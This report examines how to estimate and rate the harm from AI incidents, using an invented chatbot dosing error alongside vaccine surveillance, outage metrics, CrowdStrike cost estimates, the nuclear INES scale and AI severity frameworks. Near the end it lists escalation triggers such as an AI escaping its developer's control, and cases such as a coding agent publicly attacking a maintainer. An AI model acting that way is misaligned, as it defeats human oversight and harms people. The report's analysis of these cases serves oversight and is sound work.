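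Suppose that, in the invented incident, parents of children under two send 20% of the questions about children's medicine but 45% of the complaints. Their share of complaints is 2.25 times their share of questions. Even if they send 1.5 times as many complaints per case of harm as the average parent, their risk is still 1.5 times the average, and that is a good reason to warn them first. This comparison can't be used to estimate how many children were harmed, and it wouldn't reveal a fault that harmed every group equally.

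### Comparing the new model with the old one

The best comparison group for a faulty update is people who are using the previous version at the same time. Suppose that the old model gives a wrong dose in 0.05% of conversations and the updated one in 0.25%. The share of wrong answers attributable to the update is

**(0.25% − 0.05%) / 0.25% = 80%**

or 20,000 of the 25,000 wrong answers in the invented incident. The old model would have given the other 5,000 anyway.

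The 80% estimate is uncertain because wrong answers from the old model are rare. If pharmacists confirm 40 wrong doses in 20,000 conversations with the new model and 8 in 20,000 with the old one, the 95% range is about 57% to 91%, or 14,300 to 22,700 wrong answers. The estimate also assumes that the classifier misses the same share of errors for both models.

Providers often release an update in stages, so for a while both versions are live. The comparison is valid if the provider meets several conditions:

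- It chose at random which accounts got the update. People who volunteer for a new version may ask different questions from those who avoid it.
- It compares the same hours, because parents may ask about fever more often at night or during an outbreak.
- It keeps each account on one version and records which one. If an account switches, the provider cannot tell which model is responsible for a later illness.
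- It uses the same classifier and the same definition of a wrong dose for both groups.

Vaccine researchers rarely have random groups, so they have to approximate them. Hanson and colleagues, for example, matched people by age, sex, ethnicity, health care organisation and calendar day. They preferred to compare vaccinated people with each other, because people who refuse a vaccine may differ in ways that the records don't show. Early users of a vaccine can also be unusual. Gandhi and colleagues mention a shingles vaccine that at first seemed to increase the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome fivefold, but the increase did not last.

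If everyone already has the update, the provider can replay the same questions through the old and updated models and have pharmacists mark the answers, if its privacy rules allow this. A vaccine maker can't do this, because nobody can find out how the same patient would have fared without the injection. The replay works best for the first question in a conversation, since what a parent asks next depends on the first answer. It measures only wrong answers, not what parents would have done with the old model's advice.

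A rollback need not wait for the comparison, because two days of a staged release already provide a large sample and the records remain available afterwards.

### Google Flu Trends and proxy signals

When direct counts are slow, a signal that rises and falls with the harm can provide earlier estimates, but they can be inaccurate. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the level of flu from the number of searches on related topics, a week or more ahead of official reports. It underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates for the United States reached about twice the official level, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

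Searches had tracked flu well in the past, but healthy people also search for flu when it is in the news, and Google's changes to its search page affected what people typed. Similarly, in the invented incident, the first news story could lead many parents to ask the chatbot whether their child had taken too much syrup. A provider that treated those questions as cases would wrongly conclude that harm was surging, possibly after the faulty model had gone offline. A proxy is useful for deciding where to look, but somebody has to keep comparing it with a direct count, such as overdoses that poison centres have confirmed.

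### The missing denominator

All these comparisons require knowing how many opportunities for harm there were, such as doses of a vaccine or conversations with a model. For AI in general, that number is usually missing. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reports of AI harm double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or detection or reporting may have improved. We cannot tell which from the number of reports alone.

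Companies and regulators know how many miles self-driving cars drive, but similar figures are rarely available for other uses of AI. Nobody records how many deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) people make. An estimated 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to manage job applications, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

Santoro finds three possible denominators in health care. If a hospital links ten injuries to its AI systems in a year, the choice of denominator can greatly change the result.

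| Denominator | Invented number | Rate of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of a model, whether or not anyone sees it | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every clinical decision in which staff respond to an AI recommendation | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Every patient visit in which an AI system is active | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

A company defending its product would probably prefer the first row, and a lawyer for the patients would probably prefer the third. The second seems the most useful for safety because it counts the times AI could have changed the treatment, but most hospital records don't identify those times. Santoro also stresses that even a well-measured rate doesn't show that AI caused the injuries. Showing that would require a comparison with similar care without AI.

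He calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. That is fair for a regulator watching a whole industry, but less so for a single incident, because the provider has the denominator in its logs.

### Six phases of an AI harm

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, from a project that Santoro advised, describes an approach meant to work without exact rates. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health agencies had to make decisions with unreliable case counts, and often classified the situation into phases instead. The paper proposes six phases for each type of AI harm.

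| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a very low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
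| Rare, mitigated | Controls keep incidents few and minor |

To assign a phase, the researchers correct the incident counts for late reports, divide by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. They tried this first on self-driving cars, where they could check the result. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days, as well as the miles driven.

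The 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, were a poor guide to the official collision records. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 would be perfect). The phases based on the two sources agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. More than half of the months had no incident in the database, although California recorded at least one collision every month from January 2019. Correcting for delays did not resolve the mismatch.

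Adjusting for distance driven also changes the interpretation of the trend. The number of incidents in the database was flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. The paper takes this as a sign that more driving, rather than worse safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are compatible with no change in the rate.

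Deepfake incidents have no official count, and deepfake tools have no measure of use comparable to miles. To approximate use, the researchers counted how often people had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and gave older bookmarks less weight. They used Google search interest in deepfakes to adjust for media attention. The data included 296 recorded incidents. After both adjustments, the level of incidents rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

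The shift appeared under all the settings the researchers tried, but varying the settings doesn't test whether bookmarks are a good measure of use. A person can make thousands of deepfakes with a tool after bookmarking it once, or use a commercial app that isn't on GitHub. The researchers also used judgement to choose the phase. The paper's rules classified the period after March 2022 as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

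The researchers conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. This seems right, though their evidence that experts would do better is thin. They read the car incidents themselves and identified when major companies entered or left California, dates that people who follow the industry would already have known.

Phases are of little use in the first 48 hours of an incident, because car incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. They are better suited to showing a regulator whether dosing errors by chatbots are becoming a lasting problem.

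### One death and no measurable rate

Suicide after chatbot use is the hardest case. The global suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 1,600 people in a population of 900 million die by suicide in an average week. A provider seldom learns of these deaths, and a few more caused by a model would not stand out.

Even a staged release with perfect information would not help much. Suppose a provider gives each of two versions of a model to 10 million people for two weeks and learns of every death. It would expect about 35 suicides in each group. If one version increased the risk by 20%, it would add seven, which is less than the difference that chance typically produces between the groups. The model may also have prevented some deaths, so its overall effect could be to raise or lower the total. OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal planning don't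 isolate the model's effect, because many of those users would have been in distress anyway.

A single case can still provide strong evidence if its details are specific enough. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* describes how European authorities had received reports of 222 unusual clots among 34 million recipients of AstraZeneca's vaccine. That number might have been within the normal range, although the comparison is rough because it sets a few months of reports against yearly rates. The cases were distinctive because low platelet counts accompanied the clots. In the dosing incident, the equivalent would be a child who took the same incorrect number of millilitres that appears in the model's answer.

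A suicide leaves no medical sign that a model played a part, but the conversation may show what the model contributed. If it supplied a method, encouraged a plan or argued against telling anyone, investigators can judge that response without knowing the background rate of suicide. They should be more careful about saying that the person would otherwise have lived, because a transcript shows only part of someone's life. Public cases are also a skewed sample, because families may sue after a death, while people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend rarely make the news.

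The provider can act before it knows whether the model caused the harm. A response that encourages suicide is a dangerous fault whether or not it changed the outcome in this case, and one confirmed example is enough reason to correct the fault and search other conversations for it. Some people in those conversations may still be at risk, and the provider can try to get them help.

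## What outage and cyber-event estimates can teach

Engineers measure outages of phone networks and online services as they happen, and insurance analysts estimate the cost of large computer failures within days. Like the provider in the invented incident, both work quickly with incomplete data. Their task is easier in one respect, because users notice when a service stops working.

### Measuring an outage while it lasts

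The simplest measure is the share of requests that fail. Chen and colleagues describe a monitor at Microsoft that raises a high-severity alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service have failed over the past 60 minutes. With steady traffic, a complete failure would trigger the alarm in about two and a half minutes, but a fault that hit 3% of calls would never trigger it. Monitors also raise false alarms, at a rate of 11.0% for Microsoft's generative AI services and 3.8% for its other services.

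The failure rate doesn't show how many people lost the service or for how long. Telecom regulators combine the two in *user-minutes*, the number of users multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. Under a rule of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), printed in the Federal Register (2004), a company generally has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. Three examples show how the two conditions work together:

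- 30,000 users × 30 minutes = 900,000 user-minutes, so the company has to report the outage.
- 7,500 users × 120 minutes = 900,000 user-minutes, so it also has to report this one.
- 1,000,000 users × 29 minutes = 29 million user-minutes, but the outage is too short to report.

The word "potentially" makes this a count of exposed users, so a customer who slept through the outage counts as much as one who tried to make a call. User-minutes also give an ambulance call the same weight as a chat with a friend, so the rule has separate criteria for facilities that handle emergency calls. Under *47 C.F.R. § 4.9*, a cable company must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage. It can meet this short deadline because it needs only a duration and a rough number of users.

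AI companies usually publish minutes of outage without the number of users. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, give the formula that OpenAI and similar companies use:

**scaled outage minutes = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes**

An outage is major if most users experience it and partial if a relatively small fraction do. The published availability figure counts a partial outage at 0.3 of its length, so a two-hour partial outage counts as 36 minutes and the service is 97.5% "available" that day. The weight is the same whether 2% or 20% of users lost access, so nobody can work out from the figure how many people were affected.

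Public complaint trackers such as Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, can reveal an outage before the company does. On April 10, 2024, complaints about ChatGPT began to rise at around 17:30, according to Chu and colleagues, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. It identified the cause at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and declared the incident over at 20:56. Complaints fell sharply once the fix reached users. Complaint counts are a good guide to when the outage began and ended, but they don't show how many people it affected, since few users report outages.

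Operators also send test requests every few minutes and record whether they get a reply. Outsiders can do this too, without the operator's cooperation.

### How often AI services failed up to 2024

Chu and colleagues collected the outages and incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, had reported on their own status pages up to August 31, 2024. The figures are now history, but they show how much the choice of measure matters. (An incident is any reported problem, and not every incident causes an outage.)

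| | ChatGPT | Claude | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of outage data | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| Outages | 70 | 30 | 32 |
| Outage minutes | 5,185 | 3,017 | 3,351 |
| Scaled outage minutes | 2,744 | 983 | 1,878 |
| Median time to resolve an incident | 1.32 hours | 0.93 hours | 1.00 hour |
| Median time between incidents | 2.04 days | 1.74 days | 3.94 days |
| Mean time between incidents | 4.01 days | 4.79 days | 8.74 days |

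The paper concludes that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. ChatGPT did fail less often by the median time between incidents, but it failed more often by the mean and had more outages per month. It also had about 1.3 times as many outage minutes per month as Claude. Scaling the minutes raises that ratio to about 2.1, because 28 of Claude's 30 outages were partial, a label the companies assign themselves.

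Over 90% of incidents at each company ended within ten hours, and most lasted between half an hour and three hours. The two 2026 disruptions mentioned earlier, which lasted 105 minutes at OpenAI and 117 at Anthropic, are also in that range, though two cases can't establish a trend. About 12% of the incident reports had only one entry, posted once the problem was over, so users got no updates from them while they waited. Only 6% of the reports included a later explanation of the cause.

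### Counting the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update with a programming error that made Windows computers crash. The company released a fix within about an hour, but affected organisations had to repair each machine by hand, which took some of them days.

The next day, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The announcement gave neither a method nor a range.

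The 8.5 million estimate may have come from crash reports, which Windows computers can send to Microsoft automatically. Engineers could recognise this fault by the distinctive traces it left. But Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), published a week later, explained that the company collects only a sample of crash reports, and only from customers who agree to share them. The reports therefore covered only some of the affected devices, so Microsoft can't have reached 8.5 million simply by counting reports. It may have scaled them up, as the provider in the invented incident does with its sample, or used other records.

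Publishing two counts of the same event can confuse readers. In *Microsoft Talks Kernel Drivers Post CrowdStrike Outage* (2024), Dark Reading initially reported that Microsoft had revised its estimate of 8.5 million affected Windows devices, then corrected the story.

A count of devices is also a poor guide to harm, since one computer may serve a single office worker and another a whole hospital ward. During the CrowdStrike outage, a research team was already sending test requests to US hospitals as part of a project to detect cyberattacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team used two kinds of probe. One checked every three hours how many of a hospital's internet addresses responded, and the other checked every two and a half hours whether its patient record system responded.

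Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption. The address checks alone would have missed 206 of these, and the record-system checks alone would have missed 460. The probes had been running for two weeks before the failure, so the team also had a base rate. Record systems failed to respond about 6 times a day before July 19 and 128 times on that day.

The team then investigated 1,098 disrupted services and classified 239 of them as directly relevant to patients, such as systems for viewing scans or monitoring unborn babies. This count doesn't show how many patients were harmed, and some hospitals may have had backups that the probes couldn't detect. The probes had collected the data within hours, but the study appeared exactly a year after the failure. Such a system would be useful during an incident only if someone analysed and published its results the same day.

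### Estimating the cost of the CrowdStrike failure

Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, published a cost estimate on July 24, five days after the update. Its *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) counts 124 disrupted companies among the 499 Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. Parametrix then used a financial model to estimate their direct losses at $5.4 billion. The average was $44 million per affected company, but Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives a range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Applying the overall average to an airline would have understated its loss by more than two thirds.

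Parametrix also monitors more than 6,000 technology companies, about 300 of which report an interruption on a normal workday. On July 19, 700 did. Attributing all 700 to CrowdStrike, without subtracting that base rate, would have overstated the effect by about three quarters.

Other analysts adapted models they already had. Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024), from a reinsurance broker, describes five steps:

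1. Find simulated events in existing models of cyber disasters that resemble the failure.
2. List how they differ from it, for example in duration or in whether somebody caused the damage on purpose.
3. Adjust them for the affected versions of Windows, CrowdStrike's market share and the observed length of the outage.
4. Keep only the types of insurance that cover lost business, since an accident involves no ransom or stolen data.
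5. Calculate the loss for a range of assumptions, from moderate to extreme.

The results differed in what they measured as well as in size.

| Analyst | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of 499 large US companies | $5.4 billion |
| Parametrix | The insured part of those losses | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| Coalition | Insured losses of US holders of cyber insurance | At most $960 million, possibly under $300 million |
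| CyberCube | Insured losses, without CrowdStrike's own insurance | $372 million to $1.4 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | Economic losses | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses | $300 million to $1 billion |

The highest figure is 18 times the lowest, but much of that gap comes from comparing total losses with insured ones. Parametrix assumes that insurance covers only 10–20% of such losses. Policies typically pay nothing for the first 4 to 12 hours of an interruption, so a company that recovered in three hours may have lost millions without adding anything to the insured total. A provider that measured harm by counting successful lawsuits would similarly undercount it.

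All four ranges for insured losses include the values from $540 million to $960 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates cover different groups of companies and Guy Carpenter used other firms' models. The estimates of economic losses agree less. Parametrix's total for 499 companies is well above the top of Guidewire's range, possibly because Guidewire covered a different group.

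CyberCube called its figures provisional while many systems were still down. *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (Day, 2024) reports that Coalition's lower figure depended on more favourable assumptions. A year later, people in the industry described the financial impact on insurers as negligible, according to *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* (Insurance Insider US). This suggests that the early estimates didn't greatly understate the losses, but it doesn't show which was closest.

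### The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre

These analysts all worked for companies that sell insurance or services to insurers. In the United Kingdom, the nonprofit Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) has rated major cyber events on a public five-point scale since 2025. The insurance industry set it up, but according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, the committee that decides the ratings consists of experts from outside the industry. Insurers wanted clearer definitions of a major event because disputes over who was behind an attack can delay payments that small companies need within days or weeks.

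The rating depends on the financial cost and the number of UK organisations affected. SCL gives a cost scale from £100 million for Category 1 to more than £5 billion for Category 5. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) reports that an event costing more than £5 billion and affecting more than 136,000 organisations is in Category 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* describes the second measure as the number of people affected, which would be a very different count.

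Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the CMC adds up six kinds of cost, including lost business, repairs to computer systems and losses in the supply chain. It estimates them by combining surveys of businesses with information from insurers and the specialists who respond to attacks (Assured, 2025). Parametrix supplies data on cloud outages, and another company supplies data on flights.

techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* lists four stages: initial review, data collection, modelling and categorisation. The CMC aims to finish within 30 days of detecting an event, but warned that it might take longer in 2025.

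The first in-depth assessment by the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) covered the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in spring 2025. It treated them as one Category 2 event that likely cost £270–440 million in total, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts*. The assessment left out other retailers that had reported incidents, such as Harrods, so the figure may understate the cost of the whole wave of attacks. Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event* reports that the rating would have been higher if the disruption had spread further through the sector. The CMC described CrowdStrike as the opposite kind of event, "shallow and broad", because it affected many companies but did much less damage to each.

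The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025 stopped production for weeks and harmed suppliers and dealers. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the CMC put it in Category 3, with an estimated cost of £1.9 billion and more than 5,000 organisations affected. Wells (2025) gives a modelled range of £1.6–2.1 billion and adds that the loss could be higher, depending on the damage to the systems that run the factories. The cost band for Category 3 is £1–5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). The whole modelled range is well within that band, so the CMC could be confident of the band without knowing the exact cost.

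The Jaguar Land Rover rating came about eight weeks after the attack. Ian Birdsey, a lawyer quoted by IT Brew, welcomed the more uniform approach but pointed out that a rating is available only after the event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* argues that the centre is nevertheless proving its value and that policymakers should take note.

An independent body of this kind could rate AI incidents too, using a scale designed for them. It would be too slow to help decide whether to withdraw a model, but its ratings would let people compare incidents at different companies. It would need data from providers, because surveys of businesses would not show how many parents had received a wrong dose.

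### Why the invented incident scores zero

In the invented incident, the model answered all 10 million conversations, so no user-minutes are lost, the status page shows 100% availability and people have no reason to report an outage on Downdetector. Microsoft's failure-rate alarm would not go off even if it could detect wrong doses, because they occur in 0.25% of conversations in the provider's own apps, far below the 4% threshold.

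Counting everyone who used the model during the 48 hours would be no better, because it would produce a very large number of user-minutes, nearly all from people who never asked about medicine.

AI model incidents also end differently from outages. When a phone network works again, its customers can make calls, and the count of user-minutes stops. Some organisations took days to recover from CrowdStrike's failure once the fix was out, but their staff could see which computers were still broken. After a provider withdraws a faulty model, a parent may still give a child a wrong dose that evening and the child may become ill the next day, but a status page would show neither event.

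The FCC's approach is still useful because it set the threshold before any particular outage, when no company knew whether the rule would embarrass it. A provider could decide in advance what rate of wrong medical answers would make it withdraw a new version. If it waits until an incident, the people setting the threshold will already know whether their choice would require a withdrawal.

### Test questions with known answers

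An outage probe checks whether a reply arrives, and a *quality probe* also checks whether the reply is correct. The provider writes a fixed set of questions, such as what dose of a syrup to give a child of a certain weight, and pharmacists supply the right answers. Software sends the questions to the live model around the clock and compares its replies with the pharmacists' answers.

Suppose the provider sends 300 such questions an hour. In the invented incident, the updated model gives a wrong dose in 4.8% of conversations about children's medicine. The previous version made about a fifth as many errors overall, so its rate in these conversations would be about 1%. The provider decides beforehand to raise the alarm if at least ten of the 300 answers are wrong.

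| | Previous version | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers expected in an hour | 3 | 14 |
| Chance of ten or more | 0.1% | 91% |

The alarm would probably go off within the first hour of the update, while the previous version would cause a false alarm about once every six weeks. If the provider took two more hours to confirm the fault and withdraw the update, the model would have given about 1,600 wrong answers instead of 25,000, assuming steady traffic. The alarm would require 7,200 extra requests a day for a model that handles 5 million conversations.

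The calculation assumes that each answer has the same independent chance of being wrong and that the test questions resemble the ones real parents ask. Once the provider has withdrawn the update, rerunning the same questions shows whether the error rate has returned to normal.

Probes also get around some of the privacy limits. The parent in a test question is imaginary, and whoever sends the question can keep the answer even if the provider stores nothing. A regulator or a pharmacists' association could therefore test a pharmacy chain's public chat from outside, much as Tully and colleagues tested hospitals. This would give an early indication of the error rate in some of the 4 million conversations the provider can't read.

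The main weakness of probes is that they can find only the faults their designers thought to test for. A set of questions about fever syrup would miss a fault limited to asthma medicine, and short questions would miss one that appears only in long conversations. Some faults also affect too few requests for probes to detect easily. Anthropic's routing error of 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so only two or three of 300 questions sent each hour would have encountered it.

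Fixed questions can also become less informative over time, because developers may correct the model's answers to those questions without correcting its answers to similar ones. A provider can limit this by keeping the questions secret from the developers and replacing some of them each month. It should keep the rest unchanged, because a completely new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so the error rate could change even if the model had not.

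## Scales for rating how severe an AI incident is

Once a provider knows that a faulty model is live, someone has to decide how urgently to respond. A *severity scale* is a fixed set of levels, with criteria for each, that lets people decide quickly and consistently. At a company, the level may determine whether to wake an engineer at 3 a.m. and whether to call the chief executive. For an authority, it may determine whether to tell other countries and whether to send medical help.

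Software companies often number their severity levels from sev-0, a total outage, to sev-4 or sev-5. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that these levels suit language models badly because they assume that a failure persists and that staff can observe it. An error that appears in 30% of attempts can look minor in a spot check and still do serious damage at scale. In the invented incident, the updated model gives a wrong dose in 4.8% of conversations about children's medicine. An engineer who tried ten typical questions would have a 61% chance of seeing no error, and might stop investigating.

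Companies rarely publish their internal severity scales, and there is no common one to use instead. An incident that one company rates "high" may be rated "medium" by another. Sidhu and colleagues point out that, without a standard classification, it is hard to compare how different providers sort their incidents.

### What a scale has to settle

Anyone who designs a severity scale has to choose whether to rate actual or potential harm. If only actual harm counts, the invented incident gets the lowest rating until somebody confirms that a child is ill, which is too late to help staff decide whether to withdraw the update. If potential harm counts, almost any fault in medical advice could get a high rating, because a wrong dose can kill. Staff who are woken every night by high ratings for faults that hurt nobody will start to ignore the alarm.

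A scale can produce one overall number or a separate rating for each kind of harm. One number is easier to act on, but responders can't tell from it whether the harm is physical or financial, and so whether to call a hospital or a bank.

Incidents can rank differently depending on whether they are scored by the number of people affected or by the share of users. A fault in half the conversations of a product with 200 users affects about 100 people. The fault in the invented incident affects only 0.25% of conversations, but that is 15,000 conversations in the provider's own apps alone. The share is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but a hospital needs to know how many people are affected.

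Harms also differ in whether they can be reversed. A child's liver damage may be permanent even if the provider restores the previous version of the model within minutes. A scale based only on the number of people harmed would give a day of nausea the same rating as a lifelong injury.

### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is an obvious template for an AI incident scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990 to help experts, governments and the public talk about nuclear events in the same terms. It runs from level 0, for events without safety significance, to level 7.

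| Level | Name | Example of what qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public receives more than the annual legal limit of radiation |
| 2 | Incident | A member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts |
| 3 | Serious incident | Radiation burns, or a near-accident with no safety systems left |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | At least one death from radiation |
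| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Several deaths from radiation, or severe damage to a reactor core |
| 6 | Serious accident | A significant release of radioactive material |
| 7 | Major accident | A very large release with widespread effects |

Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters assess three things separately: the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and the state of the plant's safety systems. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is rated level 5 because the reactor core partly melted, although very little radiation reached the public. A reader who knows only the rating would probably assume that many people were hurt.

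INES rates failures of safety systems even when nobody is hurt, but caps those ratings at level 3. A similar cap for AI would keep a frightening near miss from outranking an incident in which people died.

Raters can also issue a provisional level before the facts are complete and revise it later. The best-known example is the accident at Fukushima, Japan, which began on March 11, 2011. The Japanese authorities rated the first damaged reactor at level 4 on March 12, then gave three reactors separate ratings of level 5 on March 18. On April 12 they treated the three as a single event and rated it at level 7. If each level is ten times as severe as the last, the March 18 ratings were too low by a factor of about 100. France's nuclear safety authority had already suggested level 6 in mid-March.

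Critics noted that the provisional ratings lagged behind the accident, since much of the radioactive material had escaped before March 18. They also noted that the country responsible for the plant was the one rating the accident. And because the scale stops at level 7, Fukushima received the same rating as the 1986 Chernobyl accident, although April 2011 estimates put its release at roughly a tenth of Chernobyl's.

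The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a scale without a top level later that year. It resembles the magnitude of an earthquake:

**magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)**

where *R* is the amount of radioactive material released outside the plant, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent. Chernobyl's 5.2 million terabecquerels give a magnitude of 8.0, and the higher of the April 2011 estimates for Fukushima, 630,000, gives 7.1. This separates the two accidents, but it measures what escaped and not what it did to people. In terms of an AI incident, it is closer to a count of wrong answers than to a count of sick children.

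INES is also a tool for communication, not emergency response. At Fukushima, the authorities ordered the first evacuations on March 11, before they had assigned an INES level.

### The OECD's three tiers

Perset and Aranda define two tiers above the ordinary AI incident. A *serious AI incident* involves a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed "its capacity to cope, using its own resources". They also define matching tiers for potential harm, so an event that could plausibly lead to a death is a *serious AI hazard*.

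The tiers have no numerical criteria. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, and they list eleven dimensions that a fuller system might use, including geographic scale, reversibility and recurrence. Small incidents can add up to a serious one, but there is no rule for how many it takes.

The tiers are quick to apply because one badly injured person is enough to make an incident serious, but this also makes the middle tier very wide. One child in intensive care and 3,000 across a large country would both be serious incidents, as long as the hospitals could cope. The tier therefore would not help an authority decide how many doctors to send.

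### The MIT tracker's five levels

The most detailed numerical criteria come from a scale developed around the AI Incident Database. The scale builds on a list of kinds of harm in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones that nobody can directly observe. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that adds severity levels to ten of these kinds and uses a language model to rate each incident from published reports.

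*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a version of the same scale. The table shows three of the ten columns, based on the criteria that the research group MIT FutureTech publishes with the results.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
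| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance or a global loss of privacy |

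Criteria like these are much easier to apply than the word "serious", but they have flaws that would matter during an incident. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. "Casualties" can include injured people, so 50 injured children could be at level 2 or level 3. Level 2 rules out deaths, which suggests that level 3 starts with the first death, and the ratings below assume this. The level names could also mislead people, because a company could truthfully report that its incident was "minor" when hundreds of children were in hospital.

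The current version, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, covers 13 kinds of harm. The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker rates individual incidents, so it doesn't capture harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs. Its lowest level also includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant kind, so a "negligible" rating for physical harm may mean that nobody was hurt or that any injuries went unreported.

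An older view of the tracker, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative titles "Number of People Affected", sorts incidents by the number of people "either harmed or exposed to risk", with cut-offs at 1,000 and 1 million. This combines people affected, harmed and exposed, three groups that an estimate has to keep separate. In the invented incident, the number exposed is probably in the millions, while the number harmed may be a few dozen.

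### Criteria for involving other countries

A different approach is to skip the level and go straight to the decision. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a flowchart, published in April 2026, for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. It has three possible outcomes: *escalation*, which mobilises other countries; an *alert*, which offers them information or support; and no action. They considered 27 possible criteria and kept eight:

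1. Did an AI system play a causal role, and how certain is this?
2. Is this kind of incident within the framework's scope?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Does it belong to a pattern of related incidents?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Is it spreading across borders?
7. Is the harm irreversible?
8. Was it a near miss that warns of something worse?

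The third criterion allows people to act before anyone is hurt. Immediate triggers include a model that has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model that would make serious misuse much easier, and an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

The fourth criterion covers incidents that are individually too small to matter. Assessors group incidents that happened within a set period and share a cause, then rate the severity of the whole group. The shared cause can be the same model (technical), the same behaviour in different models (capability) or the same kind of use (contextual). The wrong doses in the invented incident involve the same model, so they would count as one large incident rather than thousands of tiny ones.

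Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten documented cases.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalation | Spying by hackers linked to the Chinese state who used Claude Code; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm to users of several chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-aligned propaganda planted where AI companies collect training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
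| No action | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

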